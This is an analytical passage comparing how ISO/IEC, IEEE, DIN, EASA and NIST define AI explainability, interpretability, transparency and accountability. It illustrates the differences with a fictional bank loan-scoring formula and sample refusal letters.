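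The definition of accountability is only the "state of being accountable", and most of the detail is in the notes. They describe somebody who has a responsibility, through regulation, agreement or delegation, and answers to somebody else for it by particular means and criteria. This is close to the relation between a bank and an applicant it has refused, although the notes do not mention consequences. TS 5723, a related specification on trustworthiness terms, adds a definition for systems, under which people can trace an action to the entity that performed it (ISO/IEC (2022)). A bank could meet this second definition by keeping good logs, even if it had nobody to hear complaints.

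ISO/IEC 22989 has no entry for interpretability. The only definition ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3 lists comes from a 2020 technical report on software testing, which defines interpretability as how well people understand the underlying technology and explainability as how well they understand how the system reached a given result. The omission had some effect outside ISO. In a policy paper, ITI (2022) acknowledged that people often use the two words interchangeably, but kept to "explainability" to match the ISO definition. The German standardization roadmap also drew on an ISO draft.

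### A specification for explainability and interpretability

ISO/IEC added "interpretability" late to the title of its main document on the subject, the technical specification TS 6254. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 6254*, the British notice of the original proposal, has only "explainability" in its title. In a tracked-changes draft from March 2025, editors inserted "and interpretability" at the head of the text (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC (2025) published the specification that September with both words in the title.

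The introduction suggests that this is because researchers discuss the same methods under either name, and ISO/IEC wanted to help companies meet legal requirements "labelled one way or another". A company facing a rule about interpretability can see from the title that the specification is relevant.

The text uses "explainability" as the umbrella term and doesn't define interpretability separately. It defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for a system's behavior. This improves on the 2022 wording because somebody has to specify the audience, and the system no longer has to express the reasons itself. An explanation is the result of expressing a reason so that people can understand it, while an interpretation is the result of a person understanding the reason, whether or not anyone explained it. For example, an engineer who works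 out from a chart why a model penalizes short job histories has an interpretation, even though nobody gave her an explanation.

ISO/IEC accepts two kinds of reason: a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, and a justification, which identifies information sufficient for choosing that decision but makes no assumption about what actually affected the system. Suppose a bank's system refuses an applicant for late payments without checking her debts, which would also have been enough to refuse her. A letter citing the late payments gives a rationale, while one citing the debts gives a justification. Both are explanations under TS 6254, but an applicant given the justification may pay off her debts and still be refused for the late payments.

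On this point the 2025 specification is weaker than the 2022 vocabulary, which at least required the factors to influence the result. ISO/IEC does define a measure called behavioural accuracy, which is how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. But the letter about debts would score well on it, since the system does refuse everyone with debts that high. ISO/IEC 22989 treats the ability to make reliable assumptions about a system's output as a separate property called predictability, which seems a better name for what behavioural accuracy measures.

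According to the specification, this tolerance is justified because several paths may lead from the inputs to a decision, and end users benefit most from hearing about the inputs they can control. An explanation may therefore "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". An applicant can reduce her debts but can't change her age, so it makes sense to tell her about the debts, though much less so if they didn't contribute to the refusal.

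ISO/IEC is more careful with "black box", which it divides into two terms. A closed box is one from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, and an opaque box is one with no structure that people can follow. This resembles Sokol and Flach's distinction between secret models and complex ones.

### Goals, stages and methods

TS 6254 explicitly excludes transparency and AI literacy from explainability. It links explanations to what each group wants to do with them:

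- Developers want to find and fix bugs, so they benefit from explanations of the system's inner workings.
- Users want to know how far to rely on a system and may have to justify their own actions to others. One example is a judge deciding whether to trust a risk score in a bail case, and another is a doctor considering whether to overrule an unusual diagnosis.
- Service providers may need explanations to demonstrate that they comply with the law.
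- Policy makers need to understand what the methods can and can't do before they write rules about them.

The text describes the loan applicant as an "end user applying for a loan". But its list of roles separates AI users from AI subjects, the people a system affects, and the applicant belongs with the subjects. The specification has a clause on AI subjects' goals, but the free preview omits it, ending partway through the clause on AI users. The full text costs 204 Swiss francs. By contrast, ISO and IEC have made 22989 available to the public, according to Holistic AI's *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available*.

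The public can read only the table of contents for the rest of TS 6254, but it is detailed enough to show the approach. The specification follows a system from inception through development, testing and deployment to monitoring, re-evaluation and retirement. For development, testing and deployment, it separately covers the explanation software and how explanations contribute to that stage. At a bank, for example, testers would check the quality of the refusal letters and also use explanations to look for faults in the scoring model.

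The taxonomy of methods begins with what the audience needs, including its expertise and how complete and deep the explanation should be. It then lists forms of explanation, such as numbers, pictures, text, examples and interactive tools. Only after that does it classify the techniques, under four headings:

- Empirical analysis examines how a system performs. It includes error analysis and ablation, in which engineers remove a part and measure what changes.
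- Post hoc methods can be local or global.
- Inherently interpretable components include legible models and models with explicit knowledge.
- Architecture- and task-driven methods build explainability into the way a system handles its task, for example by splitting the work into several steps.

Under the last heading, the contents list "rationale-based processing" separately from "rationale generation as auxiliary output". There is better reason to believe a written rationale when the system bases its decision on it than when the system merely produces it alongside the decision.

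### Transparency as a list of disclosures

In November 2025, ISO/IEC published 12792, an international standard dedicated to transparency. ISO/IEC (2025) describe it as a taxonomy of information that stakeholders may need, arranged in four levels. SC 42 prepared the standard with the European committee on AI standards, and it is also a European standard.

The context level covers the system's surroundings, including labor practices, consumer needs and environmental effects. The system level covers intended purposes, recommended and precluded uses, limitations, logging and test results. The model level includes the type of technology, the features it extracts from the inputs, the training procedure and the computing requirements. The dataset level covers the data's origin, preparation and biases.

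The levels are modular, which helps when several companies contribute to one product. Suppose a bank builds a lending system on an open-source model whose developers have documented it. The bank can refer to their description of the model's internals and write its own account of what the whole system is for. It may omit their list of recommended uses if those don't relate to lending.

But 12792 doesn't set a minimum level of disclosure for every system. ISO/IEC present the items as useful to consider in at least some cases, and an organization can weigh benefits against drawbacks to decide how much transparency its system needs. It may withhold proprietary source code, for instance, or the pay of the workers who labeled the data if disclosing it would invade their privacy. These exceptions are sensible, but a bank reluctant to disclose information could use them to withhold a lot. The headings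 also contain no item for the reason behind an individual decision, so a bank could fill in every one without telling a refused applicant anything about her own case.

The verb in the definition of transparency varies between documents. The 2022 vocabulary requires information to be "made available", TS 6254 replaces this with "communicated", and the introduction to 12792 says stakeholders "receive" it, though a later clause returns to "made available". A bank that posts a technical file on its website has made the information available, but has hardly communicated it to an applicant who doesn't know the page exists.

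### The argument over "faithful" and "truthful"

While TS 6254 and 12792 were early drafts, the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, invited people from industry, government, civil society and universities to discuss them at a workshop on 11 January 2023. Adam Leon Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, two experts from the ISO/IEC working group, guided the workshop. The Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* records the definitions the participants proposed.

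They wanted to define transparency as the availability of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information" about relevant aspects of a system. They considered "truthful" instead of "faithful" but thought "faithful" was more appropriate. The summary doesn't include a reason, and a participant named Tania asked for one in the online discussion that followed. She suggested that "truthful" demands more because it requires someone to bring out the facts, not only to represent them honestly. Smith replied that he had changed the word to "truthful" for now and added a note about the debate.

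If a biased model scores an applicant using a false generalization about people from her district, an explanation that reports exactly how it produced the score is still faithful to the model. "Truthful" could mean the same thing, or it could mean that what the explanation says about the applicant is also true. Researchers generally use "faithful" for the narrower sense, so the participants probably chose the clearer word. In the end, the ISO/IEC definitions of transparency included neither word and refer only to "appropriate" or "relevant" information.

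The workshop also proposed defining interpretability separately from explainability, as the ease with which a stakeholder can comprehend a system's objective, the reasons for its behavior and the effect of different inputs. It gave explainability a technical sense, the capability of a system to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior", and a broader policy sense that included documentation and even basic training for nonspecialists. ISO/IEC's 2025 definition of explainability looks most like the workshop's definition of interpretability, since it concerns what people comprehend and includes analysis and visualization methods. It omits the policy sense of explainability and the word "correctly".

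### IEEE's levels of transparency

IEEE took a different approach in its standard 7001-2021, published in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The standard aims to make transparency something an assessor can test. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) helped write the draft and described it in *IEEE P7001*.

IEEE defines transparency as a transfer of information from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. "Honest" rules out anything false or deceptive, which makes this definition stricter about truth than ISO/IEC's. It would probably exclude the letter about debts that the system never processed.

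The IEEE draft defines explainability as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are accessible to non-experts. It treats explainability as a subset of transparency, whereas TS 6254 treats them as separate concepts. Under the IEEE definitions, a log that only an accident investigator can read contributes to transparency but not to explainability.

The draft names five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales as they apply to robots.

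| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A timestamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
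| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualizing the log |

The levels are cumulative for investigators but not for users, so a designer may supply the interactive version without the manual. Level 1 describes what a well-designed product would already have. The drafters deliberately set some higher levels beyond the practice of the time, and in 2021 they considered the "why" and "what if" functions beyond the state of the art in robotics.

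An assessor only has to check whether the feature for each level is demonstrably present. This is practical, but a "why" function can be present and give wrong answers, so the assessor would also need to check it against the requirement of honesty. The threshold for compliance is also low. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a bank could comply by giving its loan officers a manual. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and they want companies to report the level for every group.

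In one example, a fictional company plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. It chooses level 3 for accident investigators and records that it doesn't need levels 4 and 5 because the robot has only a few behaviors and doesn't learn. A bank using a neural network couldn't give the same justification. The draft also covers loan recommendation software, but none of its five groups is specifically for people subject to a decision. If a refused applicant counts as a member of the public, the first levels entitle her to know that she is dealing with a machine and what data it collects, but not why she was refused.

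The drafters also disagreed about what a transparent system should provide. Some doubted whether a raw log was enough, but an explanation adds the system's own interpretation of events and may introduce errors. They left open whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but still not understand its behavior. The published standard seems more definite. AI Standards Hub quotes its general principle that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did.

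### What the Joint Research Centre made of them

The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, reviewed drafts of the IEEE standard and TS 6254 to see whether they could support the AI Act, then still a proposal. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, found the two highly complementary. The IEEE standard sets out the kinds of transparency a system should have without explaining how to achieve them, and TS 6254 describes methods that might achieve some of them. A bank that wanted to offer its loan officers a "why" function could take the goal from the IEEE standard and look for a technique in TS 6254.

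The reviewers scored the IEEE draft from 0 to 1 on how fully it covered each of the proposed law's requirements. It scored 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency and information to users. Although the draft was a transparency standard, it scored lowest on transparency because the proposed law required specific items in the instructions for use, while IEEE had concentrated on explaining what a system does. The scores are qualitative judgments, so their ranking is more informative than their exact values. The reviewers also thought that words such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" were too vague for assessors to apply consistently.

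Their criticism of the ISO/IEC draft was more serious. The draft catalogued methods without comparing their maturity or discussing their known limitations, although it admitted that for some methods nobody yet knew whether the explanations represent how the system reached its decision. Some methods also explain the same case differently from one run to the next. If two runs gave different reasons for refusing an applicant, the bank would have no good basis for choosing which one to send. Soler Garrido and colleagues therefore saw more immediate value in explanations for developers, who can use them for debugging and can learn their limits. For other users they recommended simpler aids, such as good documentation and well-calibrated confidence scores.

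The 2025 specification has an annex on concerns and limitations. The March draft's table of contents lists the annex's topics as people's cognitive biases, overly persuasive explanations, security and privacy, and information overload. None of the headings listed for the annex is about unstable explanations or explanations that misrepresent the model, but the clause on evaluating the explanation software may cover them.

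## The German and aviation roadmaps

A 2020 German roadmap took its definition of explainability from a draft of ISO/IEC's vocabulary. DIN, the national standards institute, produced the roadmap with DKE, the commission that handles electrical and information technology for DIN and the engineers' association VDE. The economics ministry commissioned it because the government's 2018 AI strategy listed "setting standards" as one of twelve fields of action.

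DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) involved 185 authors and 88 other participants, who worked in seven groups. The authors came from companies such as Siemens, Microsoft, Airbus and the credit bureau SCHUFA, and from universities, medical associations and the consumer-testing foundation Stiftung Warentest. Their purpose was partly commercial, since they expected standards to open foreign markets to German companies. They also wanted to bring European values into international rules.

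The German roadmap identified more than 70 standardization needs and made five main recommendations. One was a national program, "Trusted AI", to develop reproducible tests as a basis for certifying AI systems. Assessors can certify a system's explainability only if the term has a definition they can check.

### A glossary with an empty entry

The 2020 glossary calls an AI system explainable if a human can understand the factors that led to its automated decision. A footnote credits a committee draft of ISO/IEC 22989, which was then unpublished. The definition doesn't specify who identifies the factors, so a loan officer could work them out afterwards, but the final ISO text requires the system to express them. The glossary's definition also covers only automated decisions, so it is unclear whether it applies when the model recommends refusing a loan and the loan officer decides.

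The roadmap gives its own definition of transparency, which is an "open, complete, understandable and accessible presentation of information" on how an AI system functions. This includes the system's explainability (neural networks are the example given), its approach to data protection, and the quality checks during development. By this definition, a bank that cannot explain why its AI system refused an applicant is not fully transparent, however much else it publishes. IEEE also placed explainability within transparency.

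"Complete" and "understandable" are hard to achieve together, as the printout of a neural network's parameters shows.

The glossary's entry for "understandability" gives the German word *Verständlichkeit* and its English translation, but no description. Both of the other definitions rely on understanding, so the glossary leaves their most important word undefined. The description may be missing because of disagreement or simply a lack of time. The entry for semi-supervised machine learning also suggests haste, because it contains a description of how up to date a dataset is.

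### What changed in the second edition

The second edition of DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* appeared in December 2022, with contributions from more than 570 experts. It lists 116 standardization needs, adds financial services as a key topic, and revises and extends the glossary.

| Term | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | A human can understand the factors behind an automated decision | The same idea, but now a "desirable property", with "understood" in quotation marks |
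| Transparency | Open, complete, understandable and accessible presentation of information | Availability of such information, without the word "complete" |
| Understandability | Blank | The property of being traceable |
| Interpretability | No entry | How comprehensible the functioning of the underlying technology is |
| Accountability | No entry | A relationship in which an actor must explain and justify a position to a forum |

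Dropping "complete" was sensible because it removed a requirement that no bank could meet for a large neural network. The new entry for understandability is less successful. An engineer can trace every multiplication that led to a loan refusal without knowing why the applicant scored low. The glossary doesn't define traceability either, so the entry only replaces one undefined term with another. The quotation marks around "understood" suggest that whoever wrote the entry was also uneasy about it.

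The accountability entry is better. Under this entry, the forum may question the actor's explanations and pass judgment, and the actor should know that there can be consequences. The entry refers to ISO/IEC 22989, but the notes in that standard don't mention consequences, so the phrase "mentioned in", which follows many of the entries, is a weak guide to their origin. The transparency entry also refers to ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a report on software testing. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* quotes that report's definition of transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". A bank could meet this definition by giving an auditor full access, without telling the applicant anything.

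### Explainability as something to test

In the second edition's chapter on testing and certification, DIN and DKE made "explainability, interpretability and transparency" one of six test dimensions. The others cover data quality, bias, autonomy and control, performance, and safety and security. The chapter calls a system interpretable if people can comprehend it as a whole, whereas explainability "merely" requires that they comprehend which factors led to the result. It treats both as aspects of transparency, together with traceability and reproducibility.

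Reproducibility is the minimum requirement for tracing a result. A tester could check it by submitting the same loan application twice and comparing the scores. The other aspects are harder to test because they depend on people. The chapter requires transparency to suit the user and be appropriate in manner and degree, but it sets no threshold for an acceptable explanation.

The developer, a buyer or an independent body may assess a system's conformity, but only an independent body can issue a certificate. Under what the roadmap calls the neutrality principle, a requirement must be worded so that it doesn't matter which of them checks it. "A human can understand the factors" doesn't meet this principle, because the bank's own engineers would probably find the explanation clear and an outside assessor might not. A requirement that eight in ten applicants correctly identify the factor that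 lowered their score would come closer.

The rules also separate requirements for a product from methods of testing it. DIN and DKE listed TS 6254, then in preparation, among the documents on requirements. The test-method standards they listed dealt with suppliers' declarations, marks of conformity and IT security. None was specifically about explainability, although it was already an official test dimension.

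The chapter is more concrete about products that several companies build together. In its example, a credit card operator supplies transaction data, an AI company's system learns rules from the data, and a bank uses the rules to detect fraud. The operator is responsible for the data and the AI company for the rules, while the bank answers to the customer for the whole process. If the bank blocks a customer's card by mistake, it has to justify the block, but the reason may lie in data or rules that only its suppliers understand. DIN and DKE doubt that contracts can usually cover these relationships in enough detail, so they want testers to examine every module and combine the results.

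The roadmap's second edition is inconsistent about how explainability relates to transparency. The roadmap's glossary makes one part of the other, but the edition's survey of current work includes DIN/TS 92004, a scheme for identifying AI risks that lists the two as separate risk categories.

### A German guide to explainability

The roadmap's survey of standards bodies also mentioned a project on explainability, which became DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), usually known as DIN SPEC 92001-3. A DIN SPEC of this type is quicker to produce than a full standard because a temporary workshop writes it and doesn't need consensus among all interested groups. AI Standards Hub's *DIN SPEC 92001-3* (2023) reproduces the scope of the 24-page document, which describes it as a guide for any field of application and "not a requirements specification". It is meant as a basis for writing specific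 requirements later.

The guide starts from opacity and divides its sources into technical illiteracy, intentional obfuscation and system complexity. Sokol and Flach's distinction between secret and complex models covers the last two. Technical illiteracy is a useful addition because it can be remedied by training the audience instead of changing the model. A loan officer who doesn't know what a weighted sum is will find even a simple scoring model opaque.

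Its section on when people need explanations has two headings, reliability and stakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed exemptions from explanation on much the same grounds. A lender would have trouble claiming either exemption for refused loans.

Under "explanation qualities", DIN lists documentation, fidelity and accuracy, stability and consistency, psychological appropriateness, conceptual alignment, variety, and completeness. DIN separates fidelity from completeness, whereas NIST uses "accuracy" for both truth and completeness. Under DIN's list, a refusal letter that gives two real reasons out of ten can score well on fidelity and badly on completeness. Soler Garrido and colleagues had found that some methods explain the same case differently from one run to the next, which a German assessor could now describe as a lack of stability.

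The guide ends with a process called "explainability by design", in which developers analyze the requirements, design the explanations and then validate them. This is the closest the German documents come to a test of explainability, but each organization must still decide what counts as passing.

### Seven documents, seven meanings of transparency

Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, members of the roadmap's working group on foundations, then examined how far official documents agree about transparency. Their pilot study, *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, compared seven: the EU's AI Act, the ethics guidelines of an expert group that had advised the European Commission, ISO/IEC 22989, an OECD classification framework, the IEEE 7000 standard on ethical design, and guides from VDE and the German research organization Fraunhofer.

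The researchers drew up 24 criteria, each a question about whether a document "distinctly" does something. One criterion is whether the document relates transparency to explanations of particular outputs, and another is whether it names people who are affected by a system without using it. The answer could be yes, no or unclear. At least two of the researchers read each document. If they disagreed, a group of at least five, including the original readers, made the final decision and marked the item unclear if its members could not fully agree.

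All seven documents discuss transparency, but the researchers found its definition missing or unclear in the three from the OECD, VDE and Fraunhofer. All except IEEE 7000, the only one that isn't specifically about AI, relate transparency to explanations of particular outputs.

The documents differ most over who should receive the information. All of them include end users, but only four explicitly mention testing and auditing organizations, and only the AI Act and the VDE guide specifically address regulators. ISO/IEC 22989, the most widely used vocabulary, is the only one that doesn't explicitly mention affected people who are not users, such as applicants who are refused a loan.

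Genovesi and colleagues conclude that no two of the documents have completely compatible conceptions of transparency. They think one cause is that most of the documents define transparency implicitly, through the measures they propose. Another is that most of the documents other than the AI Act were written before general-purpose models became widespread, and only the AI Act dealt with companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model.

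The study is small and relies heavily on judgment. The researchers took their criteria from the same documents they were rating, and they do not report how often the readers agreed before discussion. With 24 criteria and three possible answers, it is also unsurprising that no two documents matched exactly. The more useful finding is that the documents disagree on basic matters, such as whether an auditor or an affected person counts as an audience.

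The choice of IEEE 7000 is also odd, because IEEE's standard on transparency is IEEE 7001, which covers explanations and appears in the German roadmap's bibliography. The absence of explanations from IEEE 7000 therefore doesn't show that IEEE ignores them.

### From one definition to eight questions

Four of the seven researchers later helped write a DIN document on the same problem. The project began in December 2024, and the 78-page document, DIN SPEC 91528, was published for free in August 2026. *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena et al., 2026) describes transparency as providing appropriate information for understanding the relevant parts of a system and its behavior. It adds that transparency goes beyond making information available and also addresses explainability, interpretability, traceability and causality.

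The list adds causality, which neither edition of the roadmap had mentioned in its definition of transparency. With causality included, a demand for causes can become part of a broader demand for information.

The document is built around eight guiding questions. According to the contents published by DIN, these are what information is needed, why, with what impact, from whom, to whom, how, when and in which context. This extends the fill-in-the-blanks approach of Chazette and colleagues. The question "from whom?" improves accountability because somebody has to be named as the source. In the fraud example, the source for a blocked card might be the bank, and its suppliers would have a duty to provide the reasons.

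In the project description, DIN also wanted the writers to consider information about the people involved, such as their qualifications, within the limits of data protection law. It distinguished between ways of disclosing information, such as a user manual or an answer to a specific online query. A refused applicant would find an answer about her own case much more useful than a manual.

The paper applies the eight questions to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An annex applies them to a skin-diagnosis app, a system that recommends supply decisions, and a robot that works alongside people. These examples should help companies, but the method is so flexible that two banks can answer every question carefully, arrive at different requirements, and both call the result transparency.

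In this document, "when" means a stage in the system's life cycle, as it did in the pilot study's criteria on stages, where the options were design, operation and retirement. A company could therefore establish that applicants need explanations during operation without deciding whether the explanation should arrive before the refusal, with it or six months later.

### Explainability in the cockpit

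The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes that kind of timing in its definition. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) updates a plan the agency first published in February 2020. Unlike the German roadmap, it mostly sets out the agency's own work. The technical guidance is in a series of concept papers that began in December 2021.

In these papers, EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, at an appropriate level of detail and at an appropriate time. Reliable means that the recipient can rely on the explanation. Relevance and level of detail depend on the recipient's task. Of these conditions, the German glossary's definition includes only understandability, and only in the loose sense that a human can understand the factors.

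EASA also separates explanations for engineers and accident investigators from explanations for pilots. Suppose an AI system monitors the runway through a camera and advises a pilot to abandon a landing. The pilot may need only the words "vehicle on runway", but needs them immediately. An investigator would want the camera image, the system's confidence and the exact time of the warning, and could study them for weeks. An engineer would want to know which parts of the image triggered the warning and whether the same thing happens on other approaches.

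One explanation could not serve all three, because the engineer's analysis would be useless to the pilot during the landing, and the engineer would learn almost nothing about a fault from the pilot's three-word explanation. IEEE's separate scales for end users and accident investigators reflect the same problem, but they grade what a system can provide, not how quickly it can provide it.

The main reason for specifying timing is probably that a pilot can still change the outcome. An explanation helps her decide whether to follow the advice, so it loses most of its value once the aircraft has landed. A long explanation during an approach can also take attention away from flying, even if it is accurate. The tornado alert that Phillips and colleagues discuss is short for a similar reason.

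EASA also has an easier task than the bodies that write general standards, because it knows who its users are, what training they have and what they do in each phase of a flight. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has to cover loan scoring, medical diagnosis and film recommendations, so no single time limit would make sense. Even EASA's definition refers only to "appropriate timing", without a number of seconds, so the developer has to propose a limit for the task and an assessor has to judge whether it is good enough.

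That difficulty doesn't justify leaving timing out altogether. Chazette and colleagues listed time pressure as part of the context, which shows that a general definition can include it. Timing also matters to a loan applicant, though on a scale of days. If the bank's explanation arrives after the deadline for a complaint, she can no longer use it, even if it is accurate and clear. A general standard could require an explanation to arrive while its recipient can still act on it, and let each industry set the limit in seconds or days.

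### From guidance to aviation rules

By 2023, EASA was applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules don't adequately cover. A developer on one of these projects is much less free to ignore EASA's definition of explainability than a bank is to ignore the German glossary.

Certification requirements may also affect which models developers choose. EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards are leading some applicants toward knowledge-based AI, which includes expert systems such as MYCIN. This was one of EASA's main reasons for updating its roadmap, which had focused on machine learning. This trend offers some support for Rudin's advice to build self-interpretable models when the stakes are high, though most applications EASA receives still involve learned models.

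The concept papers sort AI by how much it does. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems cooperate or collaborate with them. The aviation news service AIN (2024) reported in March that the second issue refined the guidance for Level 1 and added guidance for Level 2. In that issue, EASA described explainability as one of its foundation concepts, along with learning assurance and ethics-based assessment.

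The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. An engineer can check a learned system's explanations before it flies, but checks on a learning system may no longer hold after it has learned something new. The roadmap also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, which helps to keep responsibility with the people who design and operate it.

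European aviation has since moved toward formal rules. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, with three months for public comment. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, acceptable ways of complying, and guidance. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but hopes to extend the framework to other areas of aviation later. The consultation covers both crewed and uncrewed aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

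EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August 2026 on a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds Level 3, or "advanced automation". At this level, the human user may supervise from a distance or not be present during the operation, which makes the timing of explanations a harder question. A remote supervisor may have to understand a warning without seeing or feeling what the aircraft is doing, so the explanation would need to convey more detail in the same few seconds. If nobody is supervising, there is no one to receive a real-time explanation, and the only explanation available is in the records kept for engineers and investigators.

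## The definitions compared with NIST's principles on one loan decision

The bank, the applicants and the formula in this section are fictional. The bank's AI system scores applications with a weighted sum that an algorithm fitted to past loans:

Score = 20 + 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt − 3 × missed payments

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the system approves any application that scores 30 or more. One applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 50 and 4 missed payments. Her income adds 30 points to the starting score of 20, her debt subtracts 20 and her missed payments subtract 12. That leaves 18, so the bank refuses her the loan.

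Even with a formula this simple, there is no single answer to what should have been different. She would have scored exactly 30 with no missed payments, with a debt of 20, with an income of 84, or with two fewer missed payments and a debt of 35.

The comparison uses four responses, three of them to this applicant:

- The formula: the bank sends her the whole formula with her own figures filled in.
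- The short letter: "Missed payments and debt lowered your score."
- The false letter: "You have not been in your job long enough." This is clear but untrue, because the model does not use length of employment.
- The approval: another applicant has the same debt and missed payments, but his file gives his income as 2,000, or two million euros. The highest income in the training data was 150. The system approves him with high confidence and reports that his income raised his score.

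### The responses under NIST's principles

The formula satisfies the Explanation and Explanation Accuracy principles, since it is the model itself. Whether it satisfies the Meaningful principle depends on the applicant. If she overlooks the units and enters her income and debt in euros, she gets a score of 10,008 and will probably conclude that the bank made a mistake. The bank could check her understanding by asking whether someone with her income, a debt of 40 and one missed payment would get the loan. The correct answer is yes, with 31 points. More information doesn't always help people answer such questions. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the fuller version overloaded them.

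The short letter is true and easy to understand, so it satisfies all four principles, although she could not use it to answer the bank's question. It also leaves out her income, which added points but can still be the largest reason for the refusal, depending on what she is compared with. Suppose a typical approved applicant has an income of 80, a debt of 40 and one missed payment, and so scores 41. Compared with that person, she loses 10 points for income, 9 for missed payments and 4 for debt. Both the letter and this comparison describe the formula correctly, and the Explanation Accuracy principle doesn't require the bank to state what it compared her with.

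A bank may prefer the short letter because it keeps the formula secret. If the bank also tells her that either no missed payments or a debt of 20 would have been enough, she can work out that each missed payment counts as much as 7,500 euros of debt. If she also learns that she was 12 points short, she can calculate both weights exactly. Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations together can expose proprietary details that no single explanation reveals.

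The false letter satisfies the Explanation and Meaningful principles and fails Explanation Accuracy. She might act on it by staying in her job for two years before applying again, and if nothing else had changed she would still score 18.

The approval fails only on Knowledge Limits. The explanation is clear and correct, because an income of 2,000 adds 1,000 points and brings the score to 988. The highest possible score for an income within the training data is 95. If the system measures confidence by the score's distance from the approval threshold, it will assign the highest confidence to incomes furthest above its training data, so a confidence threshold alone would not catch the problem. One possible cause is that someone entered a monthly income of 2,000 euros in the wrong field. In that case, the applicant's annual income is 24,000 euros, which should be entered as 24, and his correct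 score is 0.

### The definitions side by side

The table below sets the other definitions against NIST's principles.

| Definition | Explanation | Meaningful | Explanation Accuracy | Knowledge Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC vocabulary, 2022 | The system expresses important factors | In terms that people understand | Implied by "influencing" | No counterpart |
| ISO/IEC specification, 2025 | The system enables people to comprehend the reasons | For a given audience | Implied for a rationale, but not for a justification | No counterpart |
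| German roadmap, 2020 | The factors are open to understanding, whoever identifies them | By "a human" | Implied by "have led to" | No counterpart |
| Aviation roadmap | The application gives information on how it produces results | Understandable and relevant, with suitable detail and timing | "Reliable" | No counterpart in the definition |

These definitions describe systems rather than letters, so the next table applies them to the four responses by assuming that each response is the only account of the decision that anyone has.

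| Response | NIST | ISO/IEC, 2022 | German roadmap, 2020 | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Passes if she can follow it | Passes, since many people can follow it | Passes for the same reason | Passes for an auditor, but probably too detailed for her |
| Short letter | Passes | Passes if these are the important factors | Doubtful, because it omits income | Passes if it arrives in time |
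| False letter | Fails Explanation Accuracy | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Approval | Fails Knowledge Limits | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The German definition sets an oddly strict standard for the short letter. DIN and DKE refer to the "factors that have led to" a decision, without the word "important", so the letter would have to include income, which is one of the factors that produced the score. They probably did not mean to require every factor, since a large neural network may have thousands.

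Of the three definitions, only the aviation one clearly distinguishes the applicant from the auditor in the case of the formula, because it requires a suitable level of detail. EASA wrote it for aircraft, but that requirement is easy to apply to banks.

### Accuracy without a test

The false letter fails every definition in the table, but NIST's separate accuracy principle is still useful because neither the ISO/IEC nor the German definition gives an assessor a way to check whether the stated factors are the real ones. The words "influencing" and "have led to" only presuppose that they are. The short letter and the false letter are equally plain, and both mention things that lenders commonly consider, so someone who has only the two letters cannot tell which is true.

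An assessor with access to the system could change the stated factor and run the application again. Raising the length of employment from one year to twenty leaves the score at 18, but removing the missed payments raises it to 30. This test takes a few minutes, but the applicant cannot run it herself.

A less careful test could pass the false letter. Suppose most applicants who had recently changed jobs also had heavy debts and several missed payments. The rule "new job, so refused" would then predict most of the bank's decisions correctly, even though the model does not use it. The false letter could therefore score well on ISO/IEC's measure of behavioral accuracy. Phillips and colleagues cite a similar warning from Lakkaraju and Bastani that an explanation can mimic a model's predictions and still mislead people.

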